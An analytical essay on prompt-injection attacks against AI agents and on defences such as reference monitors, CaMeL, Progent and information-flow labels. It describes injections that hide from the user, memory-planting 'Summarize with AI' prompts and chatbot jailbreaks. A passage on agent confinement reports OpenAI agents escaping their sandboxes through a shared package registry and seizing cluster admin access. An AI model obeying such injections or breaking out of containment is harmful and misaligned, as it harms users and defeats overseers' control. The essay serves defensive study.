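Bunq's existing filters caught a crude injection with high confidence but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction data. Blue41 discussed fixes with the bank, including withholding descriptions from the assistant when a question doesn't require them and restricting the links it can put in a reply. The two companies then checked that bunq's changes had solved the problem.

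This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no customer losses and no money moved apart from the two cents. They also give no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. Blue41 has a reason to stress that filters aren't enough, because it sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, and another version of the case study ends by offering the firm's help. However, the adaptive attacks on injection detectors support the same conclusion.

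Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* describes similar tests of a banking assistant, using an uploaded PDF and the reference text on a bank transfer. European transfer references allow only 140 characters, which limits what an attacker can write. In the PDF test, giving the model a plausible reason to repeat suspicious text seemed less likely to trigger the safeguards than ordering it to do so.

### What the final reply leaves out

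A reply can also mislead by omission. Suppose a user asks an agent how much they spent in March, and an injection in the transaction records makes the agent send money to a stranger. The agent then replies with the March total without mentioning the payment.

In August 2026, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often this happens. They call a successful injection "covert" if the agent's final reply doesn't reveal it and "overt" if it does. The attack success rate is the sum of the two:

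attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

They tested four models on 949 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, taken from a later version of AgentDojo. GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the attack. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it labelled 198 as covert, while two human reviewers labelled 201.

Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successes from older attacks to learn why some stayed hidden. An agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. In 71% of the overt cases, the agent had finished right after the attacker's task. In 68% of the covert cases, it had returned to the user's task before finishing. The researchers therefore wrote an injection that posed as a follow-up from the user and told the agent to return to the original request after doing the attacker's task.

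The table gives the results for this attack as percentages of all 949 pairs. Task Shield is a defence that checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's task.

| Model | All successes, no defence | Covert successes, no defence | All successes, Task Shield | Covert successes, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 23.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
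| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 17.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 | 17.9 |

Task Shield reduced successful covert attacks on every model, but the attacks that still succeeded were more likely to be covert. On Qwen, the covert share of successful attacks rose from 65% to 96%. A user of the defended agent would face fewer successful attacks but would be even less likely to notice one from the agent's replies.

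Attacks with similar ordinary success rates can differ greatly in how often they succeed covertly. On Llama, an older attack called ChatInject succeeded 32.1% of the time, almost the same rate as the new attack, but only 2.6% of its attempts were both successful and covert.

"Covert" here refers only to the wording of the reply, and a user might notice the attack in other ways. The attack often spoiled the user's own task. Qwen completed 90% of the tasks without an attack and 35% under this one, so many users would have received a poor answer and might have wondered why. A stolen payment would also appear on the next bank statement. The tests covered single requests, and none of the four models is newer than 2025.

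Sometimes part of the harm comes from what the agent leaves out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an injected instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack shown, everything the user reads looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

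### Agents that post in public

The recruitment site Remoteli.io let strangers write much of what its Twitter bot posted under its name in 2022. Willison reported at the time that one user got the bot to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people tried the trick before the bot shut down. Few readers probably believed the accusation, since they could see the tweet that asked for it, so the main harm was embarrassment.

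Willison told Ars Technica that an injection probably doesn't matter if only the person using the tool sees the output. That was reasonable for bots where the user typed the attack. In the bunq test, the customer was also the only reader, but someone else had written the injection.

A scheme from September 2025 made better use of an account's reputation. To stop malicious advertising, X doesn't allow links in promoted posts. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) describes how scammers got round this:

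1. They paid to promote a video and put a malicious link in the "From:" field below it, which X apparently didn't scan.
2. They replied to the post, tagged Grok and asked where the video came from.
3. Grok answered with the link, in a public reply under an advertisement that could attract hundreds of thousands of views.

Some of the links led to fake CAPTCHAs and information-stealing software. Nati Tal, head of research at Guardio, the security firm that found the scheme, pointed out that Grok could also improve a link's search ranking by repeating it. Over a few days, Guardio counted hundreds of accounts using the scheme, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts, but it gave no number of victims with these counts. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025) repeats the warning but also relies on Guardio's research.

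Grok's answer was apparently correct, because the link was in the "From:" field. A model trained to be more accurate would give the same answer. The harm came from readers treating a link in Grok's post as safer than one in an advertisement. Grok was also a confused deputy, since its account could display a link that the advertiser wasn't allowed to post. In May 2026, an attack using Grok's Morse-code reply exploited the same account's standing, but the reader was a payment bot.

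### Pages written to influence AI answers

Website owners have long written pages to rank well in search engines. Many now try to get AI systems to cite or recommend them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites research by Aggarwal and others showing that authoritative language, quotations, citations and statistics affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. An honest expert would use these too, so their presence doesn't prove manipulation. A more useful test, taken from AI peer review, is whether the evidence improved along with the verdict.

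*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting pages controlled by sellers would lead a shopping agent to recommend products with known flaws. The study rewrote pages in 22 ways across 600 recommendation cases. The largest increase in the rate at which the agent recommended flawed products was 83.2 percentage points.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes tests of commercial products by Nestaas and others in which manipulated pages raised the recommendation rate for a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Even without the manipulation, the systems recommended a camera that didn't exist about a third of the time. The products have changed since then, so the figures may no longer hold.

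Many of these tests give the model the manipulated page, whereas a real attacker also has to get the system to find it. The survey mentions one attack that always supplied the same ten products, so its high success rate is little evidence that an AI search would have found the promoted one. Attackers may be able to get their text found by posting it on sites with user-generated content. The study of deep-research agents cites a finding that about 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions were to such content. This figure indicates how much strangers could influence the answers, but it doesn't measure their actual influence.

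Some companies get users to bring the manipulated text to the assistant, so the assistant doesn't have to find it. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

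The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction. A stored instruction could affect answers long after the click, like the forged bank details in the household agent's memory. A user who later asked for a product recommendation would have no obvious reason to connect the answer with the button.

### The one-dollar Chevrolet

In 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, discovered that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then got it to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. The Decoder noted that Bakke had given the chatbot its answer.

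The screenshots spread widely, and Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive told Business Insider that attempts to manipulate the chatbot failed far more often than they succeeded, and that people had spent hours trying. The reporter checked some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) also says in passing that the offer was not legally binding, but this is a journalist's statement, not a court ruling.

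Bakke was the only person who could claim to rely on the offer, and he knew that it came from his own instruction rather than a decision by the dealer, so it gave him no good reason to believe he had bought a car. The offer resembles a jailbreak whose only reader is the attacker. If the dealer's software had automatically honoured any price the chatbot agreed to, the offer would have been a command and would have taken effect regardless of what Bakke knew.

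Another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. He got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300. A salesperson at the dealership who saw only the final offer might have believed it, because the discount was plausible.

### A refund that Air Canada didn't offer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time. Air Canada refused, because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with that policy.

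British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had shown all of these and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

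Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct policy didn't help the airline's defense, because the airline couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other.

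Nobody had manipulated Air Canada's chatbot, so this was not an attack, but the case shows that a reader can reasonably trust a false output. Whether trust is reasonable depends on what the reader knows and who presented the text. The decision has limited weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it isn't a court decision. Air Canada also never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model.

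A later ruling on a bank's chatbot went against the customer. In March 2026, Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints institute for financial services, considered a complaint from a bunq customer who had wanted to stop a dubious company from taking money by direct debit. The chatbot suggested several options, including moving her balance to a savings account. She did this, but the account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and she couldn't fully use her money for more than two months. She claimed €8,159.66.

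Kifid rejected the customer's claim for damages because the chatbot had told her, right after suggesting the transfer, that she had two withdrawals left that month. If she overlooked this, it was at her own risk. Kifid also held that the chatbot had made no automated decision, since the customer herself chose to move the money.

The two rulings are compatible. Moffatt received a false answer and the correction was on another page, whereas Bunq's customer received accurate advice with the limitation in the same conversation. Under both rulings, customers aren't expected to investigate how a chatbot works before they believe it, but under the Dutch one they are expected to pay attention to what it tells them.

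A customer who received the phishing message in Blue41's test would be in much the same position as Moffatt. The message would appear in the bank's app and might give no sign that a stranger had written part of the AI's input. The customer would know far less than Bakke did and have much better reason to trust the text. Whether the bank would have to pay is less certain, because neither ruling involved an outside attacker. Under the test in Moffatt's case, the answer would depend largely on whether the bank had taken reasonable care to stop strangers' text from shaping its messages.

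## Checking an output before it takes effect

A reference monitor is a program that checks each action a model proposes before the action takes effect. The name comes from a 1972 study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists Anderson's requirements: the monitor must check every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

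In the notation E(f(θ, c)), the monitor is part of E. An attacker may still get the model to write anything, but fewer of the model's outputs take effect.

### The argument for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat an agent's model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. Its reasoning comes down to this:

1. Persistent attackers can steer current models.
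2. A steered model does harm only if a consumer acts on what it writes.
3. A check outside the model can rest on facts that the attacker doesn't control.
4. So an agent's security must not depend on its model alone.

Strong evidence that persistent attackers can steer models comes from the adaptive attacks on published defences and from Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks with a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts.

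*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Nobody has proved this, but the case for checking outputs depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance today. Checking also matters because even a model that never obeyed an injection would pay a bill on which a thief had changed the account number.

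Most attacks on agents cause harm only when a consumer acts on the output, provided "consumer" is defined broadly enough. In an attack on ChatGPT's app for macOS, a hostile document or website planted an instruction in the app's memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. The consumer was the code that displayed images, which few developers would think of as a tool, and a monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed the leak.

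People also use an agent's outputs, and no program can intervene between a person reading a statement and believing it. The argument for checking outputs before they take effect therefore applies much better to commands and verdicts than to statements.

Some checks rest on facts outside the attacker's control, such as a list of accounts the household has paid before or the purchase date in a shop's records. A second language model that reads the same web page as the agent relies on text the attacker may control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects models as reference monitors for a related reason, which is that there is no precise specification for verifying their decisions.

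With these limits, the conclusion follows, but it applies only to relying on the model *alone*. It is not a reason to stop improving models.

### What a better model still adds

A robust model can prevent harm that a monitor would allow. In the tests of shopping agents, programs that compared prices and payees accepted every cart that resulted from a false stock claim. Claude Opus 5 rarely fell for the claim, but GPT-5.5 often did.

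Robust models also get more work done. A monitor that blocks an injected action may leave the user's task unfinished, while a model that ignores the injection continues with it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* describes a case in which a user asked an agent based on a small open model to summarise the day's appointments. One calendar entry contained an order to forward a security code. With no defence in place, the agent ignored the order and correctly reported three appointments.

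*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model robustness reduces the burden on other defences. The disagreement is about which one, robustness or the other defences, a developer may treat as a guarantee. A written policy has an advantage because, if a developer narrows the set of permitted actions and the enforcement stays correct, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model doesn't ensure that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before.

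### Agents that attack their own confinement

A capable agent might defeat the monitor. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal evaluations. Some of the models' own safeguards were switched off, and no outside attacker was directing them. OpenAI had run the agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they could all reach a shared package registry, a service from which programs download software libraries. They passed messages to one another through the registry and made it send requests to the internet for them. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

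*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment failed because it did not follow the principles. The registry was a route that nobody checked, and it gave the agents far more access than downloading packages required. This diagnosis is fair, but one can describe almost any escape afterwards as a gap in the checks. Containment may still be possible, but the incident shows that a well-funded laboratory could overlook an indirect route, and that the monitor has to withstand the model as well as the people who try to steer it.

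### Least privilege, complete mediation and information flow

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. An agent that answers a question about March's spending needs to read transactions but doesn't need a payment tool. If the application withholds that tool, an injection in the transaction records can't make the agent move money.

This works less well when the task needs a powerful tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected agent can still send private data in a plausible message, because the permission doesn't restrict what the email contains.

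Complete mediation means that every route to an effect passes through the check. Claude Code's unguarded `ping` command broke this rule. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a subtler gap in GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which asked before running commands but not before writing files in the project. One of those files held the agent's settings, including one that turned off all confirmations. An instruction hidden in a comment could make the agent change that setting and then run a command without asking. Newer versions of the editor ask before the agent changes its settings.

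Similar gaps are common in agents that people install on their own computers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. These agents usually also have written security guidance, but only the model applies it, so later text in the context can override it.

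Information flow control tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Each value carries labels, such as "from the user" or "from a stranger's email", and anything computed from it inherits them. This tracking can be precise in ordinary programs because each line uses particular variables. But any part of a language model's context can affect its answer, so the system must assume that the answer depends on everything the model read. After a few steps, every value may carry every label, a problem researchers call label explosion, and the labels no longer give the monitor anything useful to check.

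In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba described a stricter rule, under which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust and from then on may not change anything more trusted. David C recommends the same rule for permissions, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote what it reads. This rule would stop the household's agent from paying any bill, genuine or tampered with, because the electricity company has no authority over the household's account. To be useful, the rule needs controlled exceptions, called endorsements, in which someone with authority accepts a particular piece of outside data for a particular purpose.

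### One bill through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids the drop in privileges by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on the design in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection and thought CaMeL was the exception.

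Suppose the user asks a CaMeL agent to pay the electricity bill in a file. The agent would write a plan roughly like this one:

```
bill = read_file("electricity_bill")
details = ask_reader("Find the account and the amount", bill)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The payment then goes through six steps, based on the description of CaMeL by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*:

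1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the contents of the file under the name `bill`.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the bill and returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may read them.
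5. Before the payment, the interpreter gives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, which is a function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
6. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter makes the payment.

The plan is f(θ, u), where u is the user's request. It doesn't depend on the file d, so nothing in the file can add a line to it. If the bill contains a hidden instruction to send another 400 euros, the plan still contains only one payment. The instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't make payments.

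A changed account number gets through the first four steps untouched. The quarantined model correctly reads the thief's number, and the plan correctly passes it to the payment tool. Everything now depends on the policy in step 5. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a strict one, in which "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source:

if the plan calls send_money, then neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted.

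This would stop the theft, but it would also stop every other payment of this kind, because a legitimate bill also supplies the account and the amount. A more useful policy would accept a tainted account number if the household had paid that account before, and otherwise ask the user. CaMeL supplies the labels and the place to check them, but someone still has to write the policy.

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, just before the program makes each call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. Their system translates the program into a diagram of its possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as isolating a computer from the network before the response team has approved it. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. This avoids discovering a violation only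 at the last step, but because the diagram is simplified, the system can also reject safe plans.

### CaMeL's results and its limits

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much text. No injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. The drop in completed tasks is small for such a strong result, but AgentDojo's tasks suit CaMeL because they need only short plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the average plan for these tasks made about five tool calls and had four branches. When the researchers adapted CaMeL to operate a computer through its screen, the average plan had 41 calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to allow in advance for whatever the screen might show.

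Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the email has to determine the agent's actions. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but this brings back the problems of human confirmation.

A fixed plan also doesn't protect the content of each action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the message. CaMeL's scope explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text, such as a false summary.

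Information can also leak without any labelled value leaving the system. For example, a plan might contact an outside website only if a private file contains a certain word. Even if the request carries no private data, the website's owner can infer from its arrival that the file contains the word. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind in CaMeL itself, including one in which the attacker deliberately triggers an error.

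### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested several CaMeL agents working together. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The coordinator had one agent read the applicant database and another send the message. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

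The database agent and the coordinator handled this text safely, as data that their planning models never read. The coordinator's program then put the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and planned both a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

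Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The theft from Grok's wallet had the same structure, since Bankrbot treated Grok's translation as an order. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies for their test. A policy with a fixed list of permitted recipients could have blocked the email, but one based on labels would probably have missed it, because the address reached the messaging agent as part of its user's own words.

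The proposed remedy is to give agents two separate channels, one for instructions and another for untrusted values, which keep their labels. Across a new set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% is an average over a test suite, so it is weak evidence that the original design would stop an attacker who has found the gap between agents. Agents also completed less useful work with the separate channels, though the reduction was smaller with stronger models.

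### An adaptive test of Progent

Detectors and trained defences looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Most monitors have been tested only against fixed attacks, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, published in June 2026, tested Progent against adaptive ones.

Progent's rules for tool calls are a weak point because a language model writes them for each task and can widen them as the agent works. The researchers targeted these rules by presenting the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the permitted list. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

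| Setting | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |

The adaptive attack probably failed because the gentler wording, meant to reassure the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. The banking results are a possible exception. The paper dismisses the rise from 1.9% to 3.7% as within one standard deviation, but that increase of 1.8 percentage points is larger than both reported standard deviations (0.7 and 1.3). With three runs, the increase could still be due to chance.

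Much of the agent's ordinary work failed too. In the workspace setting, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, yet adding it halved the number of completed tasks. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules, and tried one hand-written attack on eight user tasks per setting. They work for a company that builds defences of this kind, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. They didn't attack CaMeL or test an attack that uses only permitted actions, which seems the most natural way to get round a monitor.

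### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Under traditional definitions of integrity, an agent is safe from injections only if untrusted input never influences a trusted output. An agent that pays an invoice violates this requirement even when it works correctly, because the amount it pays comes from the invoice, which is untrusted input.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a hypothetical agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model treats untrusted content as data and never follows instructions in it. The real agent has "relative integrity" if an attacker can make it do only what some attacker could also make the hypothetical agent do.

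More exactly, let TE(r) be the list of trusted inputs and effects in a run r, in the order they occur. For every run r of the agent, the twin must have a run r′, with the same trusted inputs, such that

TE(r′) = TE(r).

The untrusted content in r and r′ may differ. The order matters because an attacker might delay a payment until after the user has cancelled it. (This is the simpler and stricter of two versions. Dongol's main definition ignores any run whose outcome the trusted inputs alone determine, so an agent that always pays twice has a bug but not an injection vulnerability.)

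Dongol applies the definition to an agent whose user has asked it to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The table covers four invoices, and the agent obeys all of them.

| What the invoice contains | What the agent does | Could the twin do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary details | Pays Bob | Yes |
| An order to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as payee |
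| An order to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Pays twice | No |
| An order to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays, then deletes the email | No |

The agent in the second row satisfies the definition and still sends the user's money to a thief. The electricity bill with a false account number is a simpler example, since the agent and its twin would make the same payment after reading it. The definition deliberately isolates the harm that comes from a model's obedience, and Dongol says that a weakness the twin shares has to be fixed elsewhere, for example in the plan. A proof of relative integrity therefore doesn't show that an agent is protected against false data.

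The definition of relative integrity can also miss an attack on a model's verdict. Suppose a support agent's model judges whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and the agent sends the order details if it does. An email that merely claims the support desk has already verified the sender may fool the model. The agent then sends the same reply an honest customer would get, so relative integrity holds. A matching definition of confidentiality also holds, because the twin's replies already let people test guesses.

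Dongol therefore proposes a stronger property, "relative robustness", under which the twin has to reproduce the leak and the effects together. The fooled support agent lacks this property, because the same email unlocks any customer's order and no single email could do that to the twin. In recorded data from Tensor Trust, a game in which models guard accounts, one 18-character message opened 43 accounts protected by 36 different codes. Dongol selected these cases, so they don't show how often such messages work. The fix is for the model only to find the credential in the email and for ordinary code to compare it with the right one.

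Dongol used a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, to check the verdicts on agent designs. The proofs are about simplified models of these systems, so they don't certify any actual product.

### From a request to a policy

A monitor enforces whatever policy it has, even if that policy is wrong. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. The right policy is harder to write for an agent, because it gets a new task with each request, in ordinary language, and may discover what the task requires only while doing it.

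In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a correct translation of ordinary-language instructions into a formal policy must permit the same actions as the instructions in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the instructions are ambiguous. "Pay the electricity bill in this file" leaves unclear whether to pay if the company has a new account number or if the amount is three times last month's. In a rule against sharing "sensitive" data, the meaning of "sensitive" changes with the context.

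If a model writes the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted, an attacker can't influence the policy, but the model has to predict what the task will need. Letting the model widen the policy later means it can respond to what the agent finds, but also lets an attacker influence the policy by planting content for the agent to find. Progent allows later changes, which is why the adaptive attack targeted them.

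SARA, the system tested in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, lets outside text fill in the details of an authorised task but not add to the task. It kept the attack success rate to at most 0.63% in four main test settings. However, a language model judges which details belong to the task, so SARA can't give the kind of guarantee a fixed rule can.

Labels also depend on someone assigning them correctly. Most designs treat everything the user enters as trusted, although a user may paste in a stranger's text. Another system, FIDES, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

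When developers can't write an exact policy, they can use a stricter one, but legitimate tasks then fail. Dongol examined an AgentDojo task in which an injected bill makes the agent pay the attacker as well as the biller. Withdrawing the payment tool as soon as the agent reads the bill restores relative integrity, but also prevents the agent from paying the bill. Restricting payments to a list of known billers allows the legitimate payment and blocks the attacker's account, though an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

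Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would rather limit what an agent can do than write a policy for every possible task. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and propose designs in which untrusted text can't trigger any consequential action after an agent reads it. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. In one of these designs, a separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. Another model, which never reads the files, writes the email. A malicious file can then only cause itself to be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a real invoice.
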